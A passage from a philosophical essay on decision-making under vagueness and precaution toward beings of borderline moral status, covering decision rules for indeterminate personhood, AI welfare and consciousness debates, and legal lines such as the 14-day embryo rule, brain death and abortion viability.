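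Williams has two ways to answer the first criticism. Alpha could keep a record of which precisifications he has ruled out, without changing his beliefs. Or he could make up his mind that he is Omega, which Williams calls mind-making. If Alpha assumes that he acts rationally, his having invested is evidence that investing was rational, though it is strange evidence because he knows his choice was arbitrary. The record also explains how Alpha can avoid a sure loss better than it explains why he should care about the record after he has made the first payment.

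The wider dispute about Elga's argument continues. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that its assumptions are too strong and that people without exact probabilities can make a reasonable series of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes a rule that handles Elga's original bets, but also presents a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

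Elga raised a further puzzle about Williams's proposal. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a bonus worth 1 unit to decide in five minutes instead of now. Waiting seems obviously better, since he can still do whatever he would have done. But suppose he expects to choose at random with even odds. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 56, while investing now is worth 100. If he isn't, waiting is worth −94, while refusing now is worth −90. Waiting is therefore not best on either precisification, so Caprice forbids it.

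Williams's preferred solution is to assume, on each precisification, that Alpha will later do what is best on that precisification. Waiting is then worth 101 or −89, and he should wait. This doesn't help if the broker offers to toss a coin for him, because how the coin lands doesn't depend on whether he is Omega. Tossing it is worth 56 or −94 and remains forbidden, although it gives the same chances of investing and refusing as waiting does. Williams finds this bias toward making one's own choice intriguing and puzzling, but sees no argument that it is wrong. Someone who cares only about what happens to Alpha will want a better reason for treating the coin differently.

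### No room for compromise

Caprice also forbids compromises that are not best on any precisification. Williams imagines a patient who is borderline between life and death. The doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If they were unsure whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible way to limit both the risk of undertreating a living patient and the risk of wasting money on a dead one. But the excellent treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. So if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Caprice rules out the cheap treatment and leaves the doctors to choose arbitrarily between the other two options.

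*Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) shows that Caprice can also permit too much. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet and must choose whether the person who comes out will receive $20,000, receive $1, or watch Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice feels a strong sense of duty to Bob when she is watching, but otherwise hates him. If she survives, the gift to Bob is best for her, then the $20,000, then the $1. If she doesn't, the person who comes out is a stranger, and she doesn't care how much the stranger receives, so the $20,000 and the $1 tie for best. Caprice therefore permits her to choose the $1, which is absurd, because the $20,000 is better on one precisification and just as good on the other.

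Bales suggests excluding any option that is worse than some alternative on at least one precisification and better than it on none. He leaves open whether to permit compromises that pass this test. Permitting every option that passes would allow some poor compromises. Suppose Bertha, who is selfish and will also enter the Cabinet, can take $100 now, give $1,000 to the person who comes out, or arrange for each of them to get $50.01. Splitting the money passes the test, even though it beats taking the $100 by only two cents if she survives and falls short of it by $49.99 if she doesn't.

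To avoid this, Bales considers adding up an option's value across the precisifications. With one precisification on which Bertha survives and one on which she doesn't, the later payment scores 1,000, the immediate one 200 and the split 150.03. This ranks the options the same way as treating her survival as a 50 percent chance, so Bertha can compromise only by weighting the precisifications much like probabilities. The method also shares the problem of how to count precisifications.

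### Treating indeterminacy as ordinary risk

If epistemicism is true, we may not need special rules. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams discusses a voter who may have promised to vote for Mary, though Fred now has better policies. In one version, the voter has forgotten what happened. In another, the voter remembers everything, but was somewhat drunk and spoke so ambiguously that it was a borderline case of promising. Epistemicists can say that the voter is ignorant in both versions and should decide the same way in each. Williams thinks the theory of worldly vagueness he developed with Barnes could support the same approach, if we may be uncertain about unsettled matters in the way we are uncertain whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow.

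But it matters whether the voter's uncertainty is factual or moral. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if a borderline condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and you are 50 percent confident that it holds. Your alternative is worth 0.8. If your uncertainty is factual, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5 and you should choose the alternative. But Williams holds that moral uncertainty doesn't affect what a person ought to do, so if your uncertainty is moral, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and you can't know which option you ought to choose.

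Williams is inclined to call this kind of uncertainty factual, because someone can know that breaking promises is wrong and be unsure only whether there was a promise. The word "person" is a harder case. To call a being a person is to say that it has full moral claims, so someone who knows everything about a program's abilities and still wonders whether it is a person seems to be wondering what we owe it, which looks more like a moral question. If it is one, and if Williams is right about moral uncertainty, a 50 percent probability that the program is a person doesn't help to determine what we ought to do. Williams allows that it may still be rational for people who want to act morally to take such uncertainty into account.

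Another difficulty is that a small improvement breaks a tie between ordinary risks but, as Ruth Chang points out, doesn't settle a hard choice between different values. If two options have exactly the same expected value, an extra cent makes one of them better. But someone torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity will still be torn if one of them gets an extra cent. If the choice is hard because it is indeterminate how the values compare, indeterminacy doesn't behave like a probability in this respect.

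### Gaps, gluts and degrees of permission

People who give up classical logic need a different account of what is permissible. Carefully restating a moral rule can sometimes remove the problem, as with the bower bird's three rules, but sometimes it remains indeterminate whether an act is permissible. Those who think a borderline statement is neither true nor false do better to hold that we may do anything unless it is true that we may not. If they hold instead that we may do only what it is *true* that we may do, then we may do nothing when every option is borderline, which is useless advice.

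Other philosophers think that borderline statements are both true and false, so for them every borderline option is both permissible and impermissible. They can give usable advice only if they go by the fact that the option is permissible and ignore that it is also impermissible. Both groups therefore end up permitting every borderline option.

Both versions of the rule give the wrong result in a simple case. Suppose you have promised someone a blue object, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a fork that is borderline between blue and green. You should bring the spoon, but both versions also permit the fork. The rejected versions fail when the choice is between the fork and a red knife, because they forbid both even though the fork is clearly better.

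Degree theorists handle these cases more easily. They can recommend the option for which "this is permissible" is truest, which ranks the spoon first, the fork second and the knife third. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. Williams notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, is known to give wrong answers.

Mind-making permits the same borderline options as the first two views, but Williams adds a reason to prefer the spoon. A borderline choice is safe from *neutral* criticism, since anyone who condemns it must take a side on the indeterminate question. But it is still a groundless guess, and someone in the same position could just as easily have guessed the opposite. A person who wants to reliably act rightly will therefore choose a determinately permissible option whenever there is one. For example, if Alpha can pay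 for a holiday either by working before he enters the Cabinet or by leaving the work to Omega, he should do the work himself. When no option is determinately permissible, the person has to guess, and Williams thinks anguish is appropriate if a lot is at stake.

### Deleting a borderline person

Suppose an AI system that manages a company's computers has to decide whether to delete a stored program that is a borderline person. Keeping the program means a loss of 10 whether or not it is a person. Deleting it means a loss of 100 if it is a person and no loss if it isn't. These numbers are invented for illustration.

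| | The program is a person | The program is not a person |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | −10 | −10 |
| Delete | −100 | 0 |

An epistemicist who is 50 percent confident that the program is a person can calculate expected value. A degree theorist who thinks "the program is a person" is true to degree 0.05 can weight the loss by 0.05. An agent following the rule called Caprice chooses an option that is best on some precisification, while one following a worst-case rule compares only the worst outcomes.

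| Rule | Keep | Delete | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at a probability of 0.5 | −10 | −50 | keep |
| Loss weighted by a degree of 0.05 | −10 | −5 | delete |
| Caprice | best if it is a person | best if it is not | either |
| Worst case | −10 | −100 | keep |

The first two rules disagree only because they use different numbers. Both favour keeping the program if the probability that it is a person, or the degree to which this is true, is above 0.1, and deleting it if the number is lower. A degree theorist who thought it 0.5 true that the program was a person would also keep it.

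The other degree rule recommends whichever act is permissible to the highest degree. If we may do only what is best, it is 0.95 true that the system may delete the program and 0.05 true that it may keep it, so the rule recommends deletion. Suppose that deleting a person would lose 1,000. The weighted loss from deletion rises to 50, so weighting the losses favors keeping the program, but this rule still recommends deletion. This seems a good reason to weight the losses instead.

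Field's degrees of belief can't simply replace the probabilities. If we know that the program is borderline, we have zero confidence that it is a person and zero that it isn't. Multiplying each outcome of deletion by zero gives deletion a value of 0. Keeping the program has a value of −10, so the system should delete it. But if we add 100 to every number in the table of outcomes, which shouldn't affect the choice, keeping is worth 90 and deletion is still worth 0, so the system should keep the program. Someone who accepts Field's account therefore needs a different decision rule.

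If the program counts as a person on half of the precisifications, Randomize gives the system a 50 percent chance of deleting it. This is especially awkward for AI systems, because many copies may face the same decision. If 1,000 copies choose independently, each about an identical program, about 500 of the programs will be deleted. If the programs are persons, the total loss is about 55,000, compared with 10,000 for keeping them all. If they aren't persons, it is about 5,000, compared with zero for deleting them all. So the result isn't the best on any precisification. Avoiding this would require one copy's choice to bind all the others.

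The preference for determinately permissible options may support keeping the program, depending on what kind of loss the 10 represents. If it is only money that the company could permissibly spend on a program that turns out not to matter, keeping the program is determinately permissible and deleting it isn't, so the system should keep it. But if the storage is needed for patients' records and the program isn't a person, keeping it may wrong the patients, so neither option is determinately permissible.

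The worst-case rule, often called maximin, is a classic rule for choices in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Isaac Levi used a version of it as a second step, to choose among the options that a rule like Caprice permits. Williams suggests that it could describe how to avoid being reckless rather than what is permissible. Because only the worst outcome counts, the rule would require keeping the program at a cost of 99 even if only one precisification in a thousand made it a person. It can also lead someone who considers Elga's bets one at a time to refuse both, even though together they guarantee $5. Within the range of 10 to 80 percent, the lowest expected value of Bet A is −$5 and that of Bet B is −$7.50.

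The rules differ further when a compromise is available. Suppose the system can keep a partial backup, which costs 4 and loses 20 more if the program is a person. The backup is then worth −24 if the program is a person and −4 if it isn't. It isn't the best option in either case, so Caprice forbids it. The worst-case rule still favours keeping the whole program. But if the probability that the program is a person is 0.1, the backup has an expected value of −6, compared with −10 for each of the other options. Expected value favours the backup at any probability between 0.05 and 0.3.

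The system may also have incomplete information about the program. Suppose that the program is a borderline person if it can feel and clearly not a person if it can't. On some precisifications, the probability that it is a person equals the probability that it can feel, and on the others it is zero. If the system puts the probability that the program can feel at 40 percent, deletion has an expected loss of 40 on the first kind of precisification and 0 on the second, so Caprice permits either option. If it puts the probability at only 8 percent, the expected loss is at most 8, and deletion is best on every precisification. Better information about the program can therefore settle whether to delete it, even if what counts as a person remains indeterminate.

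### Advice that doesn't depend on the theory

Someone who doesn't know which theory of vagueness is true can still get some guidance from the example. If the probability or degree is clearly above 0.1, the system should keep the whole program when the alternative is to delete it. Expected value, weighted losses and the worst-case rule all recommend this, and Caprice permits it. At 0.05, weighting the losses favours deletion, while the worst-case rule favours keeping the program. Anyone proposing a precautionary policy would have to justify choosing one of these rules over the other.

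Some advice applies whatever the number is. The system should never choose an option that is worse than another on every precisification, such as a more expensive way of deleting the program with the same result. It should also treat identical programs alike if their circumstances are the same. Suppose it keeps one and deletes the other. If they are persons, it loses 110, when keeping both would have lost only 20. If they aren't, it loses 10, when deleting both would have lost nothing.

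These results depend on the assumption that being a person makes a difference of 100. If moral status instead rises gradually, it might be determinately true that deleting this program loses 50, whether or not we call it a person. The system should then keep it, and the indeterminacy of "person" doesn't affect the decision. Anyone who thinks full moral claims arise all at once can't avoid the problem this way.

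Making the program cheaper to keep helps on any of these views. If cheaper storage cuts the cost from 10 to 1, weighted losses favour keeping the program even at a degree of 0.05. At zero cost, deleting it is much worse than keeping it if it is a person, and no better if it isn't. Caprice in its original form would still permit deletion, because the two options tie on some precisifications, but Bales's test rules deletion out.

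## Precaution toward beings of doubtful or borderline status

If killing a person is gravely wrong, it also seems wrong to do something that might kill one when we could easily avoid it. McBrayer illustrates this with a businessman who owns a dilapidated building and has permission to blow it up. The building is empty all winter. In summer, homeless people sleep in its shade and children play there. They arrive on some particular day in spring, but the owner doesn't know which. He should demolish the building in winter, because doing it in summer would kill people and doing it in spring would needlessly risk killing them.

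McBrayer then supposes that a fetus is clearly not a person in the first three months of pregnancy and clearly a person in the last three. An epistemicist should treat the middle months like spring. McBrayer denies that this is an argument from ignorance, because on the epistemicist's view we know that a person begins to exist at some moment in that period. But the analogy is incomplete. The owner loses little by waiting for next winter, whereas a woman who doesn't want to be pregnant has to stay pregnant while she waits, and the fetus meanwhile comes closer to being clearly a person. The example therefore supports deciding early more strongly than it supports refusing every abortion in the middle months.

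### Caution when nothing is hidden

The owner could search the building to find out whether anyone was inside. Suppose he has searched every room and found one occupant, a being like stage 45 of the 100-stage series. He knows everything about it except whether to call it a person. If supervaluationists are right, he has nothing more to find out, so he doesn't risk learning later that he killed a person. McBrayer accepts that supervaluationists can't base caution on ignorance, and therefore turns to counting precisifications.

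Robert Williams mentions another way to extend the argument. Moral safety is the principle that if it would be wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. An extended version also forbids any act that leaves it indeterminate whether the outcome has occurred. If the outcome is the killing of a person, the extended principle protects stages 45 and 55 as fully as stage 70, but not stage 30, which is determinately not a person. Williams doesn't adopt the principle. He refers readers to a 1991 paper by Roy Sorensen for a discussion of vagueness and abortion.

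The extended principle needs its own defence, because our usual reason for avoiding a risk is that the bad outcome may really occur. One possible defence is that we should prefer determinately permissible options, which gives us a good reason to spare stage 45 when sparing it is clearly permissible. But when every option is doubtful, the principle may forbid all of them. It is also as strict as the worst-case rule, because it ignores on how many precisifications a being is a person.

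Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, asks whether caution about animals still makes sense if their consciousness is indeterminate. Like Papineau, Birch thinks that if consciousness is physical, the word "conscious" may fail to choose between a functional organization and the brain mechanism that produces it in us. Birds, fish and octopuses may have the first without the second. Their status would then be indeterminate, although they are not halfway through a gradual change. Birch considers four rules for treating such an animal:

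1. We may treat it as conscious or as nonconscious, as long as we are consistent afterwards.
2. We must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, and give it the same priority as a clearly conscious animal.
3. We must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, but clearly conscious animals always come first.
4. We must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, but clearly conscious animals get extra weight.

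The first rule adapts a permissive principle from Williams. Birch finds it disturbing that one arbitrary choice could decide how someone treats every bird and fish from then on. The second rule gives us no reason to save a clearly conscious being from torture before an indeterminate one. The third and fourth rules avoid this problem by giving clear cases priority. Under the third, no number of indeterminate animals outweighs one clear case facing the same pain. The fourth counts clear cases double, so three indeterminate animals would outweigh one clear case. But Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves human-level thought and forms its own concept of consciousness from its own experiences. By the same reasoning, these birds could give mammals, including humans, a lower priority.

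Birch allows that the third or fourth rule may be adequate for a few transitional cases, and stage 45 is one. Caution can therefore still apply there despite the indeterminacy, provided that clear persons have some priority. Properties with borderline cases, such as abuse, often matter morally. This counts against a more drastic argument, described in Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, that sentience can't matter morally if it is indeterminate.

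### Acting on a realistic possibility

At 26, Kate Bainbridge developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. After she could communicate again, she reported that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain of suction through her mouth. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, uses her case to argue that we should never simply presume that a being feels nothing when it realistically might.

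Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking whether a being is a *sentience candidate*, an *investigation priority* or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for us to identify risks and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Octopuses, adult insects and human fetuses from the start of the second trimester are candidates, while spiders and snails are investigation priorities.

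Birch wants citizens' panels to judge whether a precaution for a sentience candidate is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies, so candidates don't receive a fixed set of rights. For a fetus, the precaution might be pain relief during surgery. Birch denies that abortion becomes wrong when a fetus becomes sentient, because he thinks the ethics of abortion depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy. Precautions against suffering therefore don't settle how to treat borderline persons.

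*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) reports that Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think a probability of about one in a thousand is enough to warrant moral consideration when the potential harm is severe. They point out that we condemn drunk driving for its risk, even though that risk is often low. But consideration is much less than full protection. If the stored program from the earlier example has a one in a thousand chance of being a person, deleting it has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with a loss of 10 for keeping it. Someone who goes by expected value would therefore give the program moral consideration but still delete it.

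Both approaches are easiest to apply when there is a hidden fact. If we knew that a snail was a borderline case of sentience, it would fail Sebo and Long's test on Field's measure, just as the damaged robot fails Moret's. In practice this may not matter, because we don't know whether snails are clearly sentient, borderline or clearly not sentient, and clear sentience may be likely enough to justify precautions.

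A more practical difficulty is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that the margin of error will often leave us unsure which side of a threshold an AI system falls on. If reasonable estimates for a system run from one in ten thousand to one in ten, we can't tell whether it meets a threshold of one in a thousand. Always using the highest estimate would require us to give moral consideration to a great many systems.

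### Definitely not a person

An AI system that tries to predict people may build detailed models of them. Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, worries that a sufficiently accurate model of a person would itself be a person. A system that tested trillions of hypotheses about human behaviour might then create trillions of people and kill each one when it rejected the corresponding hypothesis. To prevent this, he proposes that the system apply a test, called a nonperson predicate, before running a model. The test returns 1 for every person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so only non-persons can receive a 0. In his later entry *Nonperson predicate*, Yudkowsky calls these answers "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person" respectively.

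The test may fail to clear some things that are not persons, but it must never clear a person. A test that cleared only rocks would meet this requirement, but nobody could build a capable AI system from the computations it allowed. Yudkowsky admits he has no useful example of such a test, and he expects the pressure to model humans accurately would tend to expose loopholes in any test. Even rare mistakes would matter, because if one cleared model in a billion is a person, a system that runs a trillion cleared models creates a thousand persons.

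This approach doesn't depend on a hidden fact. Suppose again that the acceptable precisifications of "person" place the start of personhood at stages 40, 50 and 60, and that the test must never clear a person. If it clears stage 45, it breaks this requirement on the first precisification but not the other two, so it is indeterminate whether the test is safe. It is determinately safe only if it clears nothing from stage 40 onward. "Definitely not a person" should therefore apply only where "this is a person" is determinately false.

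Because of higher-order vagueness, the edge of this zone is also unclear. If the first acceptable boundary might be at stage 38, it isn't definitely safe to clear stage 39. Designers don't have to find the edge, though. They can stop at stage 20, where a sharp line endangers no persons, because mistakenly withholding clearance from a nonperson is permitted. But if the most useful models lie just beyond stage 20, designers will want to move the line up one stage at a time, and each move will look harmless.

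The test also protects only persons. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post asks whether it assumes that personhood is all or nothing, and says they care less about a dog than about a human, but more than about a fly. A model with a dog's feelings might be definitely not a person, and then the test would allow the system to create and destroy it freely. To protect such a model, designers would need a similar test for sentience.

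### Not building doubtful cases

Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise developers not to create AI systems if it is unclear whether the systems would deserve the same moral consideration as human beings. They recommend building only systems that are clearly not persons or systems that clearly are, and treating the latter as persons. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel 2023) explains the reasons for this advice. It defines a system as having debatable personhood if it is reasonable to think that the system is a person and also reasonable to think that it falls far short of being one.

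Suppose an AI system has a 15 percent chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Schwitzgebel compares deleting it to pay for a streaming service with rolling a die for the same benefit, knowing that somebody will die if it lands on 1. But if we give these systems full rights, we must save six of them from a fire instead of five humans, and we can't freely switch off a dangerous one. If we count each system as 15 percent of a person, we would save five humans over six systems, but 34 systems over five humans. Schwitzgebel objects that this compromise still oppresses the systems if they are persons, and can still sacrifice humans for them if they aren't.

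In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel compares several sets of rights for such systems in case someone builds them anyway. Protections like those for animals would require little sacrifice from humans, but they would allow people to kill the systems for convenience. Rights weighted by probability would create legal loopholes. If the law fined thieves five times what they stole but applied only 15 percent of the penalty when the victim was one of these systems, the thief would pay 75 percent of the stolen amount and keep the rest. Schwitzgebel thinks that "patchy" rights might be the best of these options. For example, the systems might have full rights to speech, travel and protection from murder, but no right to vote or reproduce.

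His dilemma assumes that we are uncertain about a system's status, and he says explicitly that debatable personhood involves more than haziness around a borderline case. If we knew that a system was a borderline person, neither granting nor denying it full rights would determinately be a disaster. Someone who thinks that moral status comes in amounts could say that it deserves limited rights. The advice not to build systems of unclear status applies to both uncertain and borderline cases.

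McClelland objects that this advice requires a boundary between systems we are certain about and systems we aren't. Some people confidently deny that current language models are conscious, while others think the question is open, so we are also uncertain where that boundary lies. This resembles higher-order vagueness, although it concerns our evidence rather than the meaning of a word. Developers could avoid building any system near the disputed boundary, as they could with a nonperson predicate, but then they would have to stop building language models.

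McClelland suggests asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. We can rule out colour experience in sharks without knowing whether they are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Similarly, if a system has no states that would feel bad, it can't suffer, whether its consciousness is merely unknown or indeterminate. This test may have borderline cases too, but McClelland expects ordinary research to make progress on it. The test wouldn't satisfy Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who think a system without feelings could still be a person.

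### The costs of protecting too much

Precaution can harm beings that are clearly persons. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, warn that misguided efforts to protect AI systems could divert resources and concern from human beings and delay useful technology. People who believe a system is conscious may also trust it more than they should. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) argues that it is premature to devote important resources to the question when AI already causes harms such as bias and disinformation.

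Precaution requires greater sacrifices from people when it covers large numbers of beings. Suppose that each insect on a farm has a 10 percent chance of being sentient and, if it is, would suffer a thousandth as much as a human being. If we go by expected suffering, a million insects count as much as 100 people. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and two others, raises the possibility that such reasoning could make human interests a much lower priority. Birch requires precautions to be proportionate in order to prevent extreme demands, but the panels would still have to decide how to weigh a likely loss to people against an unlikely benefit to insects. In a commentary on the book, Zuradzki asks Birch to justify more fully why he gives priority to avoiding the mistake of treating sentient beings as nonsentient.

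The usual justification for precaution is that wasting resources on a machine is less bad than torturing a being that can feel. This is persuasive when precaution requires us to give up little. It doesn't apply to Schwitzgebel's fire case, where treating robots as persons may mean sacrificing five people. If it would be wrong to let five people die to save six unfeeling machines, moral safety is also a reason not to risk doing so. The choice also depends on whether the robots' status is uncertain or indeterminate. If it is merely uncertain, they may have claims as strong as the humans', and putting them second could be a grave injustice. If we know that they are borderline persons, only the humans' claims are determinate, which gives us a better reason to save the humans.

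### Welfare policies at AI companies

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that AI companies have a responsibility to start taking AI welfare seriously. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has started a research programme on AI welfare, according to *When Should We Protect AI?*, and has hired its first researcher on the subject, according to Brookings.

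Butlin and Lappas propose five principles for companies and research groups to adopt publicly. Organizations should prioritize research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems. They should develop such systems only if doing so contributes significantly to that research and they take effective steps to limit suffering. They should also proceed gradually, consulting outside experts, and share what they learn unless sharing it would help irresponsible developers build systems that might suffer. They should not make overconfident statements about AI consciousness.

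Butlin and Lappas reject a ban on research into AI consciousness, partly because developers might create a conscious system by accident. They cite Perceiver, an AI architecture that has some elements of a global workspace, though its designers didn't intend this. They say developers who discover that they may have built a conscious system should generally pause their work and not release the system. This advice resembles Schwitzgebel and Garza's but allows small, controlled experiments with systems of doubtful status when the results could protect later ones.

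The principle about communication also applies to what chatbots tell their users. Butlin and Lappas think a company shouldn't train a chatbot to insist that it can't be conscious, and suggest that the chatbot express uncertainty instead. But if there is no fact about whether the chatbot is conscious, it would also mislead users by telling them that scientists have yet to find the answer.

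## Legal and bioethical lines as stipulated boundaries

Precautions often need an exact limit that officials can enforce. Lawmakers can stipulate one without knowing where personhood begins, by choosing a boundary and making it binding for some purpose. Most countries let people vote at 18, although nobody's judgment suddenly improves at that age. A voting age of 17 or 19 would work about as well, but 4 or 60 would not. The exact age is arbitrary within a reasonable range, but it would be the line-drawing fallacy to infer from this that children and adults don't really differ.

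A supervaluationist can say that a legislature picks one acceptable precisification of a vague expression such as "old enough to vote", and may pick a different one for driving, where mistakes do different harm. An epistemicist can say that the legislature sets a known boundary somewhere near an unknown one. On either view, the legislature discovers nothing about teenagers. A legislature can even ignore the ordinary meaning of a word, as when it makes companies "persons" so that they can own property and sue. We should therefore judge a stipulation by how well it serves its purpose, and not treat a legal definition of "person" as evidence about who has a person's moral claims.

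### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament made the limit law in 1990. According to the HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, the limit is 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Until about the time it appears, an embryo can split into identical twins, so some people doubt that it is a single individual yet.

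BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* reports that Warnock freely admitted the number was arbitrary, though the committee had not chosen it at random. Regulators needed a clear limit, and, as she put it, "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can check a date more easily than an embryo's stage of development.

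The 14-day limit settles which embryo experiments scientists may do, and people who disagree about the status of embryos can accept it for different reasons. It does not imply that an embryo becomes a person on day 15. Researchers have to stop growing the embryo at the limit, which in practice means destroying it, and the law would be unlikely to require that if it recognized the embryo as a person from then on.

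At least a dozen countries have made the limit law, according to Scientific American, and scientists in the United States follow it as a standard. It stopped no projects before 2016, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. Once researchers came close, many asked for a longer limit. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the ethicist Anna Smajdor asks whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, or only a signal to the public that scientists were not allowed to do some things.

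In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) stopped prohibiting the culture of embryos beyond a fixed number of days. BioNews' *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines* explains that the society called for public conversations about this research and would allow it only under special oversight. The change replaced a day limit with case-by-case judgment, though the guidelines can't override national laws. ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025) summarizes the 2025 revision, which kept that policy and addressed only embryo models. Scientists build these models from stem cells, and the revision bans growing them to the point of potential viability. A day limit works badly for them because they don't begin with fertilization and some resemble a much older embryo from the start.

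In 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the British limit, to 28 days according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a summary of an article in favour of 28 days, gives one reason for stopping there. The neural tube, which later forms the brain and spinal cord, closes at about that time. Researchers can see it close, and this happens before neurons and sensations arise.

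On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days so that researchers could study this closure and the early formation of organs. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce. The legal limit is still 14 days.

The Nuffield Council argues mainly from the possible benefits, such as fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, likewise bases a limit on when laboratory embryos would be crucial for research, which is in the first four or five weeks, because scientists can rarely obtain miscarried or aborted embryos of that age. Arguments from benefit could justify further extensions if later embryos also proved useful, and each extension might look small. The argument about sensation provides a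 firmer stopping point. Birch counts a fetus as a sentience candidate only from the second trimester, so a limit of 30 days leaves a margin of about two months. Neither argument will persuade people who think that personhood begins at conception, since they already considered 14 days too long.

### Brain death

Before hospitals had ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped minutes later. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped, so doctors needed to know when they could end treatment or remove organs for transplant. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model law for US states, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Its supporters argued that the brain coordinates the body, so without it the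 organism no longer works as a whole. They also wanted the same person to have the same status in every state. Most states adopted the act or something close to it.

The act's wording is less exact than it looks. The usual bedside tests check for consciousness, reflexes and breathing, but not for activity in the hypothalamus, which helps to regulate hormones and keeps working in some patients who meet every other criterion. Under a literal reading of the act, these patients are alive. But the act also requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, under which the patients are dead. "Irreversible" is also unclear, since it could mean that nobody can restart a function or only that nobody will try.

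The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws, appointed a committee in 2021 to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Its members disagreed about whether a working hypothalamus rules out brain death, whether doctors need consent to test for brain death, and whether families may refuse the diagnosis. The commission suspended the work in 2023, leaving the 1981 text in place. That year, medical societies published a guideline under which hormonal activity does not rule out brain death, so doctors have a rule that the statute doesn't clearly support.

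Jahi McMath's case shows how much legal status can depend on place. Doctors in California declared the thirteen-year-old brain-dead in 2013, and the state issued a death certificate. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows religious objections to a diagnosis of brain death, and she was legally alive there until her heart stopped in 2018. The move changed which legal stipulation applied to her, but it can't have changed whether she was a person.

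Some philosophers think that a person ceases to exist when the capacity for consciousness is permanently lost. Under the act, however, a permanently unconscious patient who breathes unaided is legally alive. The act's line between life and death matters morally in a way that the voting age does not, because surgeons may remove a heart only from a dead donor. The convenience of having a rule does not excuse counting a living person as dead.

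### Viability in US abortion law

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that states could ban abortion only after viability, when a fetus could survive outside the womb with medical help. Bans still had to include exceptions for the woman's life and health. The Court said that viability usually came at about 28 weeks but might come at 24. In 1979 it told legislatures not to replace the standard with a fixed number of weeks, because the doctor had to judge each pregnancy. Unlike the 14-day limit, this line was vague by design, and it moved as medicine improved. By 1992 the Court said that viability sometimes came at 23 or 24 weeks.

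In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court kept viability as the line because it thought no other line was more workable. It also reasoned that the state could fairly protect a fetus able to live independently of the woman, and that a woman who had not acted by then had had time to decide.

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) rejected the viability line along with the constitutional right to abortion. The majority raised the familiar objection that viability depends partly on the quality of nearby hospitals. Chief Justice John Roberts would also have dropped the line, but kept a right to a reasonable opportunity to end a pregnancy.

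The majority's objection is strong if viability is supposed to reveal when a fetus acquires its moral status. It is weaker if viability is a compromise between a woman's claims and those of a developing human, since a compromise can take account of whether anyone else could keep the fetus alive. But a court that claims to interpret a constitution has less freedom to stipulate than a legislature. The Mississippi law in *Dobbs* banned most abortions after 15 weeks, a limit no less arbitrary than viability, and the Court upheld it because the majority thought legislators were entitled to choose the limit. States have since set very different limits. Texas bans nearly all abortions, Florida bans most after about six weeks, and Michigan's constitution protects them until viability.

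### Embryos in Alabama and AI systems in state law

In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court applied an 1872 law on the wrongful death of a child to frozen embryos. A patient had wandered into a clinic's storage room and dropped several embryos, and the couples who had created them sued. Earlier rulings had extended the law to fetuses at any stage of pregnancy, and the court found no exception for embryos outside the womb. Several clinics then stopped offering IVF. In March the legislature gave IVF providers immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over damaged embryos, without changing the definition of "child".

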